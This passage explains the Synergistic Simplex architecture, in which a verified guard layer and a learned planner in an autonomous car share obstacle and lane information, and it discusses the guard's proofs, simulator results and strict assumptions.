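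The drawback is that the guard stops the car unnecessarily for harmless objects beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces these stops by letting the two layers exchange information. The guard sends the obstacles' positions to the learned planner, which can then propose a new path. If the new path fails the guard's check, the car brakes. The guard also uses the network's lane detection to determine whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane. If the obstacle is in the next lane, the guard only releases the throttle.

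Safety standards normally forbid a verified component to rely on unverified learned information. Bansal and colleagues prove that this reliance is acceptable if lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other. The guard still prevents the collision when only the obstacle detector fails, but its reliance on lane detection does some harm when both detectors fail. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault makes the car's plan unsafe, f₂ the same probability for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the guard. With invented values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the probability of an unsafe plan is 0.60 without a guard, 0.20 with the older guard and 0.36 with the new one.

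They also prove that the guard must not use anything the obstacle detector depends on, such as a shared image-cleaning step, because one fault there could disable both. This is a formal version of the common-cause problem. Designers of a learned supervisor rarely have a comparable diagram to check.

In a simulator, the researchers made the network miss a parked obstacle. The unguarded car hit it in all ten runs, and both guarded versions stopped in time in all ten. With the obstacle in the neighbouring lane, the car finished one run in ten with the older guard and seven in ten with the new one. In a separate test of the other link, the planner used the guard's warnings to finish 29 of 39 runs. Ten runs without a collision support, on their own, only an upper bound of 26% on the collision rate, so the case for the guard rests on the proof, which holds as long as its assumptions do.

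Those assumptions are strict. Obstacles must be standing still or moving away, every sensor must work, and the lane detection must be correct. Bansal and colleagues treat lane detection as independent because neither detector uses the other's output, but in their experiment both outputs come from one large network that reads the same camera and laser data. A fault in the shared part could corrupt both, and the guarantee does not cover that case. The guard must also always have a safe action available. A car can usually brake safely, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load.

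Within these limits, the guard provides a reason to expect safe behaviour on untested images, which no supervisor score can do. But it protects only against collisions. It can't distinguish a child from a cardboard box or identify a red traffic light, so a system that must do either still depends on a network and on whatever statistical evidence its engineers can collect.
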